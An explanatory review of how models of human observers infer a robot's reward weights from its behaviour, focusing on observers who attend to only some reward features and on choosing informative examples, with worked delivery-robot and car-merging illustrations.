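# Models of people who attend to only a few of a robot's reward features

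## What does a person have to work out when watching a robot?

Human–robot interaction is the study of how people and robots work alongside each other, and one of its long-standing problems is how a person learns what a robot will do next. A passenger in a self-driving car and a warehouse worker who shares an aisle with a delivery robot both face this problem, and both can learn by watching. A passenger who has seen the car brake a few times to let others pass begins to expect braking. Researchers have tried to speed up this learning by choosing which examples of the robot's behaviour to show people.

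Such a method needs an observer model, which is a mathematical description of how the person watching the robot changes their beliefs about its objective with each example. Many of these models describe someone who weighs everything the objective depends on, and a smaller number describe someone who tracks only a few of those things. Both kinds start from the same account of the task.

### Rewards, features and weights

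In this literature, a robot's objective is to maximize a number called its reward. The reward depends on measurable quantities called reward features, such as the distance to other cars. Each feature has a numerical weight that determines how much it counts.

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, took highway driving as their example. A driver trades off a safe following distance against a reasonable speed, stays away from pedestrians and the kerb, and perhaps slightly prefers the middle lane. Abbeel and Ng could drive competently, but they did not believe that they could write down the numbers behind their own driving. They assumed only the form of the reward, a weighted sum of known features. If φ stands for the list of feature totals that a robot accumulates along a trajectory (its whole path through one situation) and θ for the list of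 weights, then

total reward = θ · φ = θ₁φ₁ + θ₂φ₂ + … + θₖφₖ

and the robot takes the trajectory with the highest total.

In an invented example, a car has two reward features, closeness to other cars and seconds lost. Both weights are negative because the car should keep both features small. The car has to merge in front of or behind another car. If it speeds up and merges in front, its closeness total is 1 and it loses no time. If it brakes and merges behind, its closeness total is 0.2 and it loses two seconds. With a weight of −1 on each feature, merging in front scores −1 and merging behind scores −2.2, so the car merges in front. If the weight on closeness is −5 instead, the scores are −5 and −3, so the car merges behind.

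The observer wants to learn the weights because they also apply on roads she hasn't seen. Abbeel and Ng point out that a learner who copied an expert's path down the highway would fail, since the traffic is different each time. A passenger who remembers only that the car once cut in front of a grey van has the same problem. If she has a sense of how the car weighs closeness to other vehicles against time, she can redo the comparison for a lorry, a wet road or a narrower gap. In *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, Huang, Held and colleagues (2017) ask only for a qualitative grasp of the trade-offs, so she doesn't need to be able to state any numbers.

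Huang and colleagues gave their own simulated car five reward features: closeness to the other car (weight −64), squared acceleration (−0.1), squared deviation from the initial speed (−1), turning (−0.1) and distance from the goal (−0.5). They picked these weights for a car that is not especially careful about keeping its distance, despite the −64 on closeness. They rescaled the other four features to run from 0 to 1 but left closeness on its own scale, so its weight can't be compared directly with the others. Multiplying all five weights by ten would not change how the car drives, so a person watching it can work out the weights only relative to one another.

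### Inferring the reward from behaviour

In reinforcement learning, a system receives a reward and learns behaviour that earns a lot of it. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell posed the reverse problem of finding the reward that a given optimal behaviour optimises. Usually a machine watches a human expert and infers the expert's reward. Huang and colleagues swap the roles, so that a person has to infer the robot's fixed reward weights from what it does.

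There is little direct evidence that people reason this way. Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, taught 39 people how two simulated robots move around small grids, and asked 25 of them to explain their predictions in writing. Fifteen of the 25 wrote mostly about features of the grid, their penalties and how they trade off. Two mostly copied what they had seen before, four restated the task, three wrote about how confused or confident they felt, and one fitted no category. The fifteen also predicted the robots' movements better than most of the others. This gives some support to the inverse-reinforcement-learning picture, but the sample is small, and asking people for reasons may itself push them towards reasons of this kind. When an explanation mentions one penalized tile, we also can't tell how many other features its writer had in mind.

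Huang and colleagues treat the inference as Bayesian. The observer starts with a prior, P(θ), which spreads her belief over the weights that the robot might have. She then sees examples, where an example is one trajectory of the robot, optimal for its reward, in one environment (a particular road with particular traffic, say). After each example she multiplies her belief in every candidate θ by how probable that θ makes the example:

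P(θ | examples) ∝ P(θ) × P(example 1 | θ) × … × P(example n | θ)

The probabilities multiply because, once θ and the environments are fixed, one example has no bearing on what the robot does in another.

The formula does not specify P(example | θ), and observer models differ mainly in how they define it. The strictest choice is the exact rule, which sets P(example | θ) to 1 if no other trajectory in that environment would score higher under θ, and to 0 otherwise. After a single example, the observer therefore rules out every θ under which that example is not optimal. If she began with equal belief in all candidates, she ends with equal belief in those that remain. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) uses a softer version, in which the observer expects better actions to be more likely than worse ones but does not rule the worse ones out.

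When Huang and colleagues applied the exact rule to their simulated highway, one example was enough to eliminate every wrong candidate, because each one's best trajectory differed at least slightly from the car's own. To do the same, a person would have to know every candidate's best trajectory and notice these slight differences. Huang and colleagues doubted that anyone could, and their driving study compared the exact rule with less strict ones.

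### What one example rules out

The exact rule keeps a θ only if the example scores at least as well as each alternative, that is, if θ · φ(example) ≥ θ · φ(alternative). Moving everything to one side gives

θ · [φ(example) − φ(alternative)] ≥ 0

so every comparison with an alternative trajectory puts one constraint on the weights, and the constraint depends only on the difference in feature totals. Geometrically, it cuts the space of possible weights in half with a flat plane through the origin and keeps one side. Several constraints together leave a wedge, and the true weights lie somewhere inside it.

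*Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2022) describes a delivery robot with three reward features: mud crossed, battery recharged and actions taken. Their weights are in the proportion −3 : 3.5 : −1. The robot takes a detour that avoids one mud crossing but adds two actions, so its feature totals differ from those of the straight path by (−1, 0, 2). This choice implies the constraint −θ(mud) + 2θ(action) ≥ 0. Since actions have a negative weight, the penalty for crossing mud must be at least as large as the penalty for two actions.

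The detour puts no upper limit on how much worse it is to cross mud than to take an action. Suppose that in a second environment the only way round a mud patch takes four extra actions, and the robot drives straight through. The difference is now (1, 0, −4), so crossing mud is at most four times as bad as taking an action. The observer knows that the ratio is between two and four, and the true value is three.

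The middle entry is zero in both differences because neither example involved a recharging station. An observer could watch a hundred such detours without learning anything about the weight on recharging. Lee and colleagues use this fact to classify examples by which features have nonzero entries, since those are the features an example carries information about. A difference with a single nonzero entry can reveal only the sign of that feature's weight. To learn how much a feature matters, the observer has to see it traded against another.

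The constraints also depend on which alternatives the observer compares with the robot's path. The standard algorithm changes one action of that path and then lets the robot continue optimally. In the delivery task, this produces a path that avoids the mud at first and goes through it later, which no choice of weights would make sensible. Lee and colleagues think that people rarely make this kind of comparison, and suppose that they instead compare the robot's path with the one they expected, given their beliefs so far. If so, an observer who overestimates the penalty for mud after seeing the two-action detour learns a lot when the robot drives through the mud.

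### Choosing which examples to show

Some examples of a robot's behaviour narrow down its reward weights much more than others. *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2018) illustrates this with a robot heading for the upper left corner of a six-cell grid, in which one cell is grey and the rest are white. An observer who sees its path from one starting cell can infer that neither colour is attractive and that grey is no better than white, but cannot rule out that the two are equally bad. From the top right corner, the best path detours around the grey cell, and seeing that path alone would teach the observer as much as seeing the robot's behaviour from every cell.

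Machine teaching is the practice of choosing data for a learner when the teacher already knows the answer. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a learner who must find a cut-off between 0 and 1 to within 0.001. The learner would need about a thousand randomly drawn examples, but a teacher who knows the cut-off needs to provide only two, one just on each side of it. The teacher must also know how the learner learns. The paper describes a single data point that gives one statistical method the exact slope of a line but gives the wrong slope to another method, which pulls its estimates towards zero. Examples that are ideal for one observer may therefore be poor for another.

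A robot's weights determine what it does in each environment, so choosing examples means choosing environments. Huang and colleagues choose them greedily. For every available environment, their algorithm computes what the robot would do and how the observer model would update on seeing it. The algorithm then adds the environment that most raises the observer's belief in the true weights, and repeats until it has ten examples or no further example helps.

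Greedy selection can fall short in general, because the best pair of examples need not include the best single one. Under the exact rule, the shortfall is limited. An example eliminates the same candidates whenever the observer sees it, so showing it later can never eliminate more new candidates than showing it first. Cakmak and Lopes (2012), in *Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks*, use this property to prove that greedy selection achieves at least 1 − 1/e, about 63 per cent, of what the best possible set would.

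The invented car from earlier shows what such a procedure selects. Its true weights are −1 on closeness and −1 on seconds lost. The observer knows the second weight and thinks the first is equally likely to be −1, −2, −3 or −5. The example uses three environments.

- On an empty road closeness is zero whatever the car does. It drives on without delay, all four candidates predict this, and the observer's belief in the true weight stays at one quarter.
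- In the merge described above, braking costs two seconds. Candidates −1 and −2 predict that the car will cut in, while −3 and −5 predict that it will brake. The car cuts in, and belief in −1 rises to one half.
- In a second merge braking costs only 1.2 seconds. Now −1 alone predicts cutting in. The car cuts in all the same, and belief in −1 rises to one.

The algorithm shows the second merge and stops. A merge is useful only if the candidates predict different actions, and it is most useful when the car came close to choosing the other action. Cakmak and Lopes found the same pattern on their navigation maps, where the algorithm started its demonstrations near points where two routes were almost equally good. With random starting points, a computer learner needed about 16 times as many demonstrations on two of the tasks and 8 times as many on the other two. That learner used inverse reinforcement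 learning, and a human observer might gain much less from the chosen starting points.

People seem to take this into account when they teach. Ho and colleagues had participants walk to one of three goals on a grid, and told some of them that a partner would have to learn the goal from their path. For two of the goals, one route was less ambiguous than the other. Participants who were showing the goal to a partner took the less ambiguous route in an average of 1.82 of three rounds, compared with 1.05 for those who were only collecting the reward.

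All of these calculations require the observer to know the right features. Huang and colleagues assume that the human knows the features relevant to the task, and they leave to future work how the robot and person come to agree on which features matter. Lee and colleagues assume that the person knows everything about the robot's world except the weights, and in their experiment they told participants what the features were. An idealised observer who knows all the features and updates correctly on every one of them is a full Bayesian observer. A passenger is not told the features, and she may be watching little besides the gap to the next car. A bystander who has not noticed the mud sees only that the robot took two more steps than it needed to, so he cannot infer from the detour how much weight it gives to mud.

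## How can an observer who tracks only a few features be modelled?

The bystander could overlook the mud in several ways. He may assume that the ground makes no difference to the robot, or know that it could but never look. He may partly notice the mud, or notice it on one trip and miss it on the next. Each case needs its own observer model, and an example that teaches one observer the truth can leave another with a false belief.

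### Two hazards and four routes

In an invented example, a delivery robot receives a penalty of 1 for every step. Crossing a patch of mud adds a penalty of wₘ and crossing a noisy area adds wₙ, each of which is either 1 or 3. (In the reward they would appear as negative weights.) Going around either hazard takes two extra steps. The observer knows the step penalty and initially considers the four possible pairs of wₘ and wₙ equally likely. She watches the robot in one environment, where the direct route runs through both hazards. The table lists each route's penalty under each pair, leaving out the steps that all four routes share.

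| Costs (mud, noise) | Through both | Round the mud only | Round the noise only | Round both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | **2** | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 1, 3 | 4 | 5 | **3** | 4 |
| 3, 1 | 4 | **3** | 5 | 4 |
| 3, 3 | 6 | 5 | 5 | **4** |

Suppose the true costs are wₘ = 3 and wₙ = 1. The robot goes round the mud and through the noise. No other pair of costs makes that the lowest-cost route, so a full Bayesian observer who applies the exact rule assigns probability 1 to the true pair after one example.

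Suppose an observer's attended features, the reward features she takes into account, include mud and steps but not noise. The simplest model has her assume that every feature she does not track has a weight of zero. This zero-weight observer has two candidates, wₘ = 1 and wₘ = 3, both with wₙ = 0, and she applies the exact rule to the whole route. The robot should have driven through the mud if wₘ were 1, for a penalty of 1 instead of 2, and gone round it if wₘ were 3. She correctly becomes certain that wₘ = 3, but she remains wrongly certain that wₙ = 0 because her candidates never included the true pair.

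A prior-keeping observer knows that noise may matter to the robot, but she takes nothing from the examples about it. If A is the set of attended features and θ(A) stands for their weights, her update is

P(θ | examples) ∝ P(θ) × P(what example 1 shows about A | θ(A)) × … × P(what example n shows about A | θ(A))

In the delivery task, she considers only whether the robot entered the mud and for which values of wₘ it would have done so, ignoring the rest of the route. She too concludes that wₘ = 3, but her belief about wₙ does not change. She ends with probability 1/2 on the true pair and 1/2 on (3, 3).

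The two observers now predict different things. On a route with one noisy area and no mud, the zero-weight observer is sure that the robot will drive through. It does, because the noise penalty of 1 is less than the penalty for a two-step detour, so her prediction is correct even though her weight for noise is wrong. The prior-keeping observer gives even odds. If three noisy areas lie in a row and a two-step detour avoids them all, the robot takes the detour, which surprises the zero-weight observer. The prior-keeping observer expects it, provided that she considers noise when predicting, because the detour has a lower penalty whether wₙ is 1 or 3.

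Her belief about noise stays the same only if she initially treated wₘ and wₙ as independent. Someone who thinks that a robot careful about mud is probably careful about noise too might start with probability 0.4 on each of the pairs (1, 1) and (3, 3) and 0.1 on each of the other two. Learning that wₘ = 3 then raises her belief in wₙ = 3 from 0.5 to 0.8, although she never looked at the noise, and leaves 0.2 on the true value, wₙ = 1.

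### A detour with no visible reason

If the true wₙ is 3 instead of 1, the robot goes round both hazards and takes four extra steps. The full Bayesian observer again ends with probability 1 on the truth, and the prior-keeping observer again ends with 1/2. The zero-weight observer assumes that noise has no weight, so she expects the robot to go round only the mud if wₘ = 3, taking two extra steps, and to drive straight through if wₘ = 1. Neither candidate predicts the route she saw, so the exact rule gives both a probability of zero and she cannot form a posterior.

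Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, proved a general version of this failure. They represent a learner's view of the world as a matrix that converts the true features into the ones she perceives, and the matrix can drop or reweight features. If it hides something that the true reward depends on, truly optimal behaviour looks suboptimal under every reward the learner can express. The proof requires, roughly, that the achievable feature totals form a smooth shape, so that any small change in the weights shifts the best behaviour a little. A robot with four separate routes does not meet this condition, which is why the zero-weight observer could make sense of the first example. The learners in the paper are algorithms, and a person who sees one puzzling detour presumably does not abandon everything she believed.

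Noise-tolerant rules allow for an observer who tracks only a few features. *Optimizing for Robot Transparency* (Huang, 2019) relaxes the exact rule in two ways. Both can start from a candidate's shortfall, which is how much less reward the robot's route earns than the best route, when both are scored by that candidate's weights. The observer may keep every candidate whose shortfall is below some threshold. Alternatively, she may keep all the candidates and multiply her belief in each by e^(−λ × shortfall), where a larger λ makes her stricter.

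After the double detour, the zero-weight observer finds a shortfall of 2 for wₘ = 3, because the robot took 4 extra steps when 2 would have been enough, and a shortfall of 3 for wₘ = 1. With λ = 1, her belief in wₘ = 3 rises from 0.5 to 0.73. If the robot had driven through the noise, the shortfalls would have been 0 and 1, and her belief would also have been 0.73. Under both candidate weights, the detour round the noise counts as two wasted steps, so it cancels out and leaves her belief about mud sound, though she learns nothing about noise.

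This depends on her knowing the penalty for each step and on the two detours being separate. If either condition fails, she attributes the behaviour to the wrong feature.

Suppose first that she doesn't know whether the penalty per step is 1 or 0.5, and thinks both equally likely. A detour that seems pointless to her loses less reward if the step penalty is lower, so when she sees the double detour, her probability that the penalty is 0.5 rises to 0.80. It would have been 0.59 if the robot had crossed the noise. The robot went further because it dislikes noise, but she concludes that it doesn't mind a longer trip. The detour round the mud is then also weaker evidence about the mud penalty, since a robot with a lower step penalty would go round the mud even if the mud penalty were lower.

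Suppose instead that a single two-step detour avoids both hazards, and that the true costs are wₘ = 1 and wₙ = 3. Driving straight through costs 4 and the detour costs 2, so the robot takes the detour because of the noise. The full Bayesian observer learns nothing, because under every pair the direct route costs at least as much as the detour. The zero-weight observer reasons that the robot would not take a two-step detour to avoid mud with a cost of 1. Under the exact rule she becomes certain that wₘ = 3, which is false. Under the tolerant rule with λ = 1, she gives wₘ = 3 a probability of 0.73, which rises to 0.88 if she sees a second such detour.

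When the robot takes two separate detours, the exact rule produces a contradiction that the observer can notice, but a shared detour fits her beliefs perfectly. The prior-keeping observer makes the same mistake, since she also weighs the mud against two steps as if nothing else were at stake. Her uncertainty about noise does not prevent the error about mud, and she ends up assigning probability zero to the true pair.

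### Attention by degrees

Both observers so far either track a feature or ignore it. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) lets attention vary by degrees, but with the roles reversed, so that a person demonstrates a task and the robot infers the person's reward. The paper deals with people who neglect part of a task while demonstrating it. For example, someone showing a robot how to carry coffee across a table may keep the cup upright but pass a laptop at varying distances, even though the distance matters to her.

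Standard models of such a demonstrator have one number, β, for how consistently she follows her own reward. Merker and colleagues give each feature its own sensitivity:

P(trajectory | θ, β) ∝ exp(β₁θ₁φ₁ + β₂θ₂φ₂ + … + βₖθₖφₖ)

If the sensitivity βᵢ is large, the demonstrations reliably reflect feature i. If βᵢ is zero, the feature drops out of the formula, and every value of its weight θᵢ fits the demonstrations equally well. The robot estimates which sensitivities are low from how much each feature varies across the demonstrations, because it assumes that people hold steady what they are attending to. It then asks about the features that vary most. The method uses only a high and a low level of β, which the researchers tuned on simulated people. They set the low level to zero for their simulated demonstrators, but acknowledge that real people may give a feature less attention without ignoring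 it.

The formula can also model someone watching a robot. It then gives the probability she assigns to each route the robot might take, and βᵢ sets how strongly feature i affects her expectations. The table applies the formula to the delivery robot, with full sensitivity (β = 1) to mud and steps and three levels of sensitivity to noise. The middle column uses the first example, where the true costs are 3 for mud and 1 for noise. The last column uses the shared detour, where they are 1 for mud and 3 for noise. All beliefs start at 0.5.

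| Sensitivity to noise | Belief in the true wₙ = 1 after the robot crosses the noise | Belief in the false wₘ = 3 after one detour round both hazards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.73 |

As her sensitivity to noise falls, she learns less about noise and draws a stronger false conclusion about mud. At half sensitivity, a noise penalty of 3 counts as 1.5 to her, which is less than the penalty for two steps. She therefore expects the robot to cross the noise under either value of wₙ, and learns little when it does. She would learn more if the true wₙ were 3 and she saw the robot go round a noisy area, which would raise her belief in wₙ = 3 to 0.67. Even at full sensitivity she moves a little towards the false value of wₘ, because this softer rule gives the tied options under the pair (1, 1) equal probability.

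At zero sensitivity, the model combines the two earlier ones. The observer's belief about noise stays at its prior, like the prior-keeping observer's. She also judges every route as though noise did not affect the reward, like the zero-weight observer, and makes the same mistake about the shared detour.

Sensitivity and weight enter the formula only as a product. Merker and colleagues point out that demonstrations alone cannot show whether a person cares little about a feature or did not attend to it. An observer's predictions are ambiguous in the same way. If a passenger predicts that the robot will drive through the noise, she may believe that the robot gives noise little weight, or she may not have thought about noise.

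Eye movements offer evidence about attention that does not depend on anyone's choices. In *Understanding Teacher Gaze Patterns for Robot Learning* (2019), a robot infers a demonstrator's reward partly from where she looks. The method penalises any candidate reward that gives a feature of one object less weight than a feature of another object she looked at less often. It thus treats a lack of looking as evidence that a feature matters less, which is a milder form of the zero-weight assumption. Merker and her co-authors instead treat inattention as missing evidence. Their reading seems the better fit for an observer who watches the robot instead of teaching it, because her gaze would be better evidence of what she had noticed than of what she believed mattered in the robot's reward.

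### Attention that moves

An observer may also attend to different features at different times. Suppose she updates in the prior-keeping way but tracks only one feature, the mud or the noise, on each viewing, and she sees the first example (mud 3, noise 1) twice. A full Bayesian observer would learn nothing from the second viewing. This observer ends with probability 1 on the truth if she watches the mud first and the noise second, but remains at probability 1/2 if she watches the mud both times. If a fair coin toss decides which feature she watches on each viewing, her average belief in the truth is 1/2 after one viewing, 3/4 after two and 1 − (1/2)ⁿ after n.

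Repeating an example can therefore be useful, though it never is under the exact rule with fixed attention. The 63 per cent guarantee for greedy selection also no longer follows, because what an example rules out now depends on which features she is watching when she sees it.

There seems to be no published model of people who watch a robot and track only a few of its features. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a follow-up by the same team, comes closest, but there too the robot learns about the person rather than the reverse. The robot shows a person two trajectories and asks which she prefers, and the model gives her a separate set of sensitivities to the features for each question. The robot may first explain which feature it is unsure about, such as distance to a person, and ask her to focus on it. It then sets her sensitivity to every other feature to zero for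 that question. If the two trajectories do not differ in the named feature, her answer carries no information. Her answer also cannot show how she trades that feature against the others, because the model assumes that she ignored them. The robot assumes these sensitivities rather than estimating them from her answers, although the researchers did test the explanations on people.

The robot in *Asking Smarter Questions* also needs a starting belief about the person's weights. Where earlier demonstrations revealed little about a feature, the robot gives it a weight near zero if it seems irrelevant to the task, and leaves its weight completely open if it is relevant but was badly demonstrated. The zero-weight and prior-keeping observers differ in the same way. In simulation, this starting belief gave rewards 13.0 per cent better after five questions than the usual method, which takes the demonstrations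 at face value. Moving only the irrelevant features towards zero helped less. The paper attributes much of the gain to discarding misleading evidence about the badly demonstrated features. Trusting that evidence would be the robot's version of the shared-detour mistake. If the robot wrongly decides that the person demonstrated a feature badly, it discards good evidence and does worse until her answers replace it.

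These models do not explain why attention moves. *Selective Particle Attention* (2020) describes one possible mechanism, in which a reinforcement learning system keeps a set of guesses about which visual features matter for its task. At each moment, some of the guesses switch to whichever features are most active, much as a flashing light catches the eye. The system then favours the guesses that best predicted the reward it then received. A person watching a delivery robot does not see its reward, so a model of her would need another signal, perhaps her own failed predictions of its route. Under such a model, a surprising detour round a noisy area might make her notice the noise.

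### Which models researchers have compared with people

Huang compared several observer models with the judgments of people who had watched a simulated car. The participants rated how well each of four trajectories in a new situation matched the car's driving style, and she correlated each model's predictions with the average ratings in each condition. The correlations were 0.34 to 0.40 for her five noise-tolerant models, 0.40 for a model that compares the new situation with remembered examples, and 0.40 to 0.61 for combinations of the two approaches.

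She set the tolerance of these models by trying powers of ten from 0.00001 to 100,000 and keeping the value for which the algorithm chose the largest number of distinct examples, reasoning that people should need several. She did not choose it to match anyone's ratings. All the noise-tolerant models considered all five of the car's features, so the correlations do not show which features the participants attended to. She also simulated passengers who ignore one feature, but she did not fit those models to the ratings.

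*Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (Lee, Simmons and Admoni, 2024) comes closer to following an individual. It represents a person's beliefs as a cloud of points, each a possible set of weights. Points that agree with an example keep their full share of belief, and the others lose more the more they conflict with it. If almost no belief is left, the program resets the cloud. It also updates the cloud when the person answers a test question, so a wrong answer changes what the robot shows next. Narayan used a cloud of this kind to plan a single sequence of examples for all his participants.

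Both versions still assume that the weights are the only thing the person doesn't know, so the program treats every wrong answer as a false belief about a weight. If she predicts that the robot will take two steps to avoid mud when it would drive through, she may indeed have the wrong weight for mud. But if she forgot that the robot can recharge on the way, the program will still adjust its estimate of her beliefs about the weights, and may then show her another example about mud. The program then misattributes her mistake, much as the zero-weight observer misattributes the robot's detour.

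Nobody seems to have fitted a model of limited or shifting attention to people watching a robot. Doing so would require separating what a person believes about a feature's weight from whether she was thinking of the feature at all, and ratings of whole trajectories reflect both. Psychologists have estimated attention weights for decades in a simpler setting, where people learn to sort objects into categories and the experimenter chooses the objects' features.

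## Which examples tell such an observer anything?

An observer can attend to a feature and still miss small differences in it. A passenger who watches how close the car gets to other vehicles will probably notice the difference between a gap of 12 metres and one of 6, but not between 12 and 11. An example is informative to her only if it contains a salient change, a difference in an attended feature that is large enough for her to notice. An observer model has to specify how large that difference must be and what she compares the example with.

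### The salient-change rule

For each candidate θ that she still considers possible, the observer predicts what the robot would do in the environment she is watching. She compares this prediction with what the robot does, one attended feature at a time. Let φᵢ(seen) be the total of feature i on the trajectory she sees, φᵢ(θ) its total on the trajectory that θ predicts, and δᵢ the largest difference in feature i that she overlooks. The rule is

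discard θ if |φᵢ(seen) − φᵢ(θ)| > δᵢ for at least one attended feature i

and she keeps θ otherwise. If several trajectories are equally good under θ, she keeps θ as long as one of them passes. An example tells her something if it makes her discard at least one candidate that she still held.

An observer who attends to every feature and overlooks nothing (every δᵢ is zero) follows the exact rule. If the trajectory she sees is optimal under θ, it is one of the trajectories that θ predicts, so θ passes. If it is not optimal, its total reward differs from that of every trajectory θ predicts, so at least one feature total differs too, and θ fails.

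Overlooking small differences can help an observer who has the wrong features. Under the exact rule, the zero-weight observer had no candidate left when the delivery robot took separate detours round mud and noise. If she overlooks differences of up to two steps, she keeps the true mud penalty of 3, under which she expected a route two steps shorter than the one she saw. She discards a penalty of 1, under which she expected the robot to drive through the mud. She still makes the shared-detour mistake, because there the robot avoids mud that she would expect it to cross if the penalty were 1.

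No published work seems to state the rule in this form. It combines attended features with a cut-off that Huang and colleagues apply to whole trajectories. The closest published rule that works feature by feature is for a robot learning from a person. In *Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021), a robot arm carries a cup and a person pushes the arm when it takes a path she dislikes. The robot converts the push into a corrected path and finds the feature whose total differs most between the corrected path and the one it had planned. It updates the weight of that feature alone:

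new θᵢ = old θᵢ + α × [φᵢ(corrected path) − φᵢ(planned path)]

where α sets the size of the step. The reason for updating one weight is that someone who pushes the cup down towards the table may also pull it towards herself by accident. A simulated person who made such mistakes had to correct the robot in 3.56 time steps on average, compared with 5.24 when the robot updated the weight of every feature that had changed. When the simulated person made perfect corrections, the two versions did equally well.

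This rule has no threshold, so a tiny change counts if it is the largest, but one almost as large does not. The derivation also assumes that raising a feature's weight mainly changes that feature on the robot's best path. The delivery robot violates this assumption, since a higher mud penalty makes its best path cross less mud but take more steps.

Giving each feature its own threshold avoids competition between features, but it can miss small differences that add up. A car that is slightly closer, faster and jerkier than expected may seem different to a passenger even though no single feature passes its threshold. Such combinations are probably common, because a car that leaves smaller gaps also tends to brake differently. Merker and colleagues, whose method also evaluates each feature's variation separately, acknowledge that features are often correlated in practice.

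### Three ways to measure a difference

Huang and colleagues reduce the difference to one number, d, the distance between the trajectory the observer sees and the one θ predicts. They tried three versions of d, each assuming a different limit on what people can perceive or work out.

The reward difference is the shortfall from the delivery example:

d = θ · φ(predicted) − θ · φ(seen)

The model describes someone who has trouble comparing the total rewards of two trajectories. The difference between those rewards, d, can be close to zero even when the trajectories look nothing alike. For example, under some weights the car barely prefers merging in front to merging behind. Doubling every weight in θ doubles d without changing how the car drives, so different choices of θ need a common scale before one cut-off for d can apply to all of them.

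The average physical distance compares positions at each of the T moments of the trajectory:

d = (1/T) × Σ ‖position predicted at time t − position seen at time t‖

Huang models an observer who cannot tell similar-looking paths apart. The model measures similarity by straight-line distance, which roughly matches how people judge similarity when they cannot easily separate the dimensions of what they see, as with an object's location. The two trajectories being compared must last equally long, or the researcher has to align them in time first.

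The strategy distance uses only the type of manoeuvre:

d = 0 if both trajectories follow the same strategy, and ∞ otherwise

This observer treats every merge behind another car as the same event. Merging behind was one of eight strategies in the driving simulator, two in each of four classes of environment. In the largest class, with two thirds of the 21,216 environments, the car reached its goal without interacting with the other vehicle.

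A made-up example of a car merging shows how the two visual distances differ from the salient-change rule. A passenger sees her car slow down and pull in behind a van. She is considering the true weights and three wrong candidates, each of which predicts a different manoeuvre. The table leaves out sideways movement, and its last column gives the largest fall in speed from one second to the next.

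| Manoeuvre | Position after 1, 2, 3 and 4 seconds (m) | Average distance from the car she saw (m) | Final gap to the van (m) | Sharpest drop in speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen, and predicted by the true weights | 20, 38, 54, 70 | 0 | 12 | 2 |
| Follows more closely | 20, 39, 57, 75 | 2.25 | 7 | 1 |
| Brakes late and hard | 20, 40, 54, 70 | 0.5 | 12 | 6 |
| Merges in front | 22, 46, 72, 98 | 14 | 6 | 0 |

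An observer who uses the strategy distance discards only the candidate that merges in front. She keeps the one that follows closely, although Huang and colleagues suspect that people form very different impressions of a car that gets close to another vehicle and one that stays back.

When the observer uses the average distance and a cut-off of 1 metre, she also discards the close follower. She keeps the late braker, although a passenger would immediately feel the difference between it and the true car. Their positions differ by 2 metres at one moment and not at all at the other three.

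Under the salient-change rule, what she discards depends on which features she attends to. If she attends only to the gap and overlooks differences of up to 4 metres, she discards the close follower and the car that merges in front. If she attends only to braking and overlooks differences of up to 1.5 metres per second, she discards the late braker and the car that merges in front, but keeps the close follower. If she attends to both features, she discards everything except the true weights.

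The average distance can also reflect differences that don't affect the reward. Suppose a car overtakes a lorry on the left, and overtaking on the right would have given the same total for every feature. An observer who expected the right-hand pass would see a large physical distance and might discard a good candidate, which she would keep under the salient-change rule.

### How strictly the observer judges

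Both noise-tolerant rules work with any of these distances. The observer either discards θ if d is greater than a cut-off τ, or multiplies her belief in θ by e^(−λd). The exact rule is the cut-off rule with the reward difference as d and τ = 0. For the strategy distance the two rules are the same, because d is always either zero, which makes e^(−λd) equal to 1, or infinite, which makes it 0. Two rules and three distances therefore give five distinct models.

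When d is the reward difference, e^(−λd) is essentially the formula used in maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a method for machines that learn from imperfect demonstrators. In that method the demonstrator makes the errors, but here the robot acts optimally and the person watching makes them. The original formula also divides by a normalising factor, which Huang and colleagues left out after finding that it made little difference.

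The number of examples worth showing depends on τ. Suppose we use the average distance, the observer initially believes equally in the four candidates, and there are two environments besides the merge above. In a queue of slow traffic, the close follower's path is 5 metres from the true car's on average, the late braker's is 1 metre away, and the third candidate's is identical to the true car's. At a red light, the late braker's path is 4 metres away and the other two are identical to the true car's. The algorithm then chooses as follows.

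| τ (metres) | Examples worth showing | Final belief in the true weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Merge | 1 |
| 1 | Merge, red light | 1 |
| 3 | Merge, queue, red light | 1 |
| 20 | None | 1/4 |

At τ = 0, the merge alone is enough to teach the observer the true weights, and at τ = 20, nothing the car does is informative. The observer needs several examples only when τ is between these values. Huang and colleagues aimed for this range when they chose τ, and they also required the observer's belief in the true weights to rise by at least 0.1 between the first example and the last. They set λ in the same way, with a large λ corresponding to a small τ.

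To test the effect of a wrong setting, Huang simulated observers who were twice as tolerant or twice as strict as the algorithm assumed. The tolerant observers learned almost nothing from any of the sequences. They began with 1,000 equally likely candidates and eliminated so few that their belief in the true weights stayed close to zero. The strict observers learned well from most of the sequences chosen for noise-tolerant observers, but not from random examples or from the single example that suffices under the exact rule. It therefore seems safer to overestimate an observer's tolerance than to underestimate it. The original settings may also be far from the best values, since the search for τ and λ tried only powers of ten and a factor of two mattered.

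Some evidence suggests that τ = 0 describes people badly. Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2021), in *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave 54 people two or three examples of a simulated robot's behaviour in each of three small grid worlds, then asked them to predict its path in new ones. One group saw the examples that narrow down the weights most under the exact rule, and the other two saw examples that narrow them down less. The first group found the best path in 61 per cent of the tests and the others in 65 and 67 per cent, but the differences were not statistically significant. People also tended to rate the examples with the most information as the least informative. With 18 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest effect, but an observer who followed the exact rule would have shown the opposite pattern.

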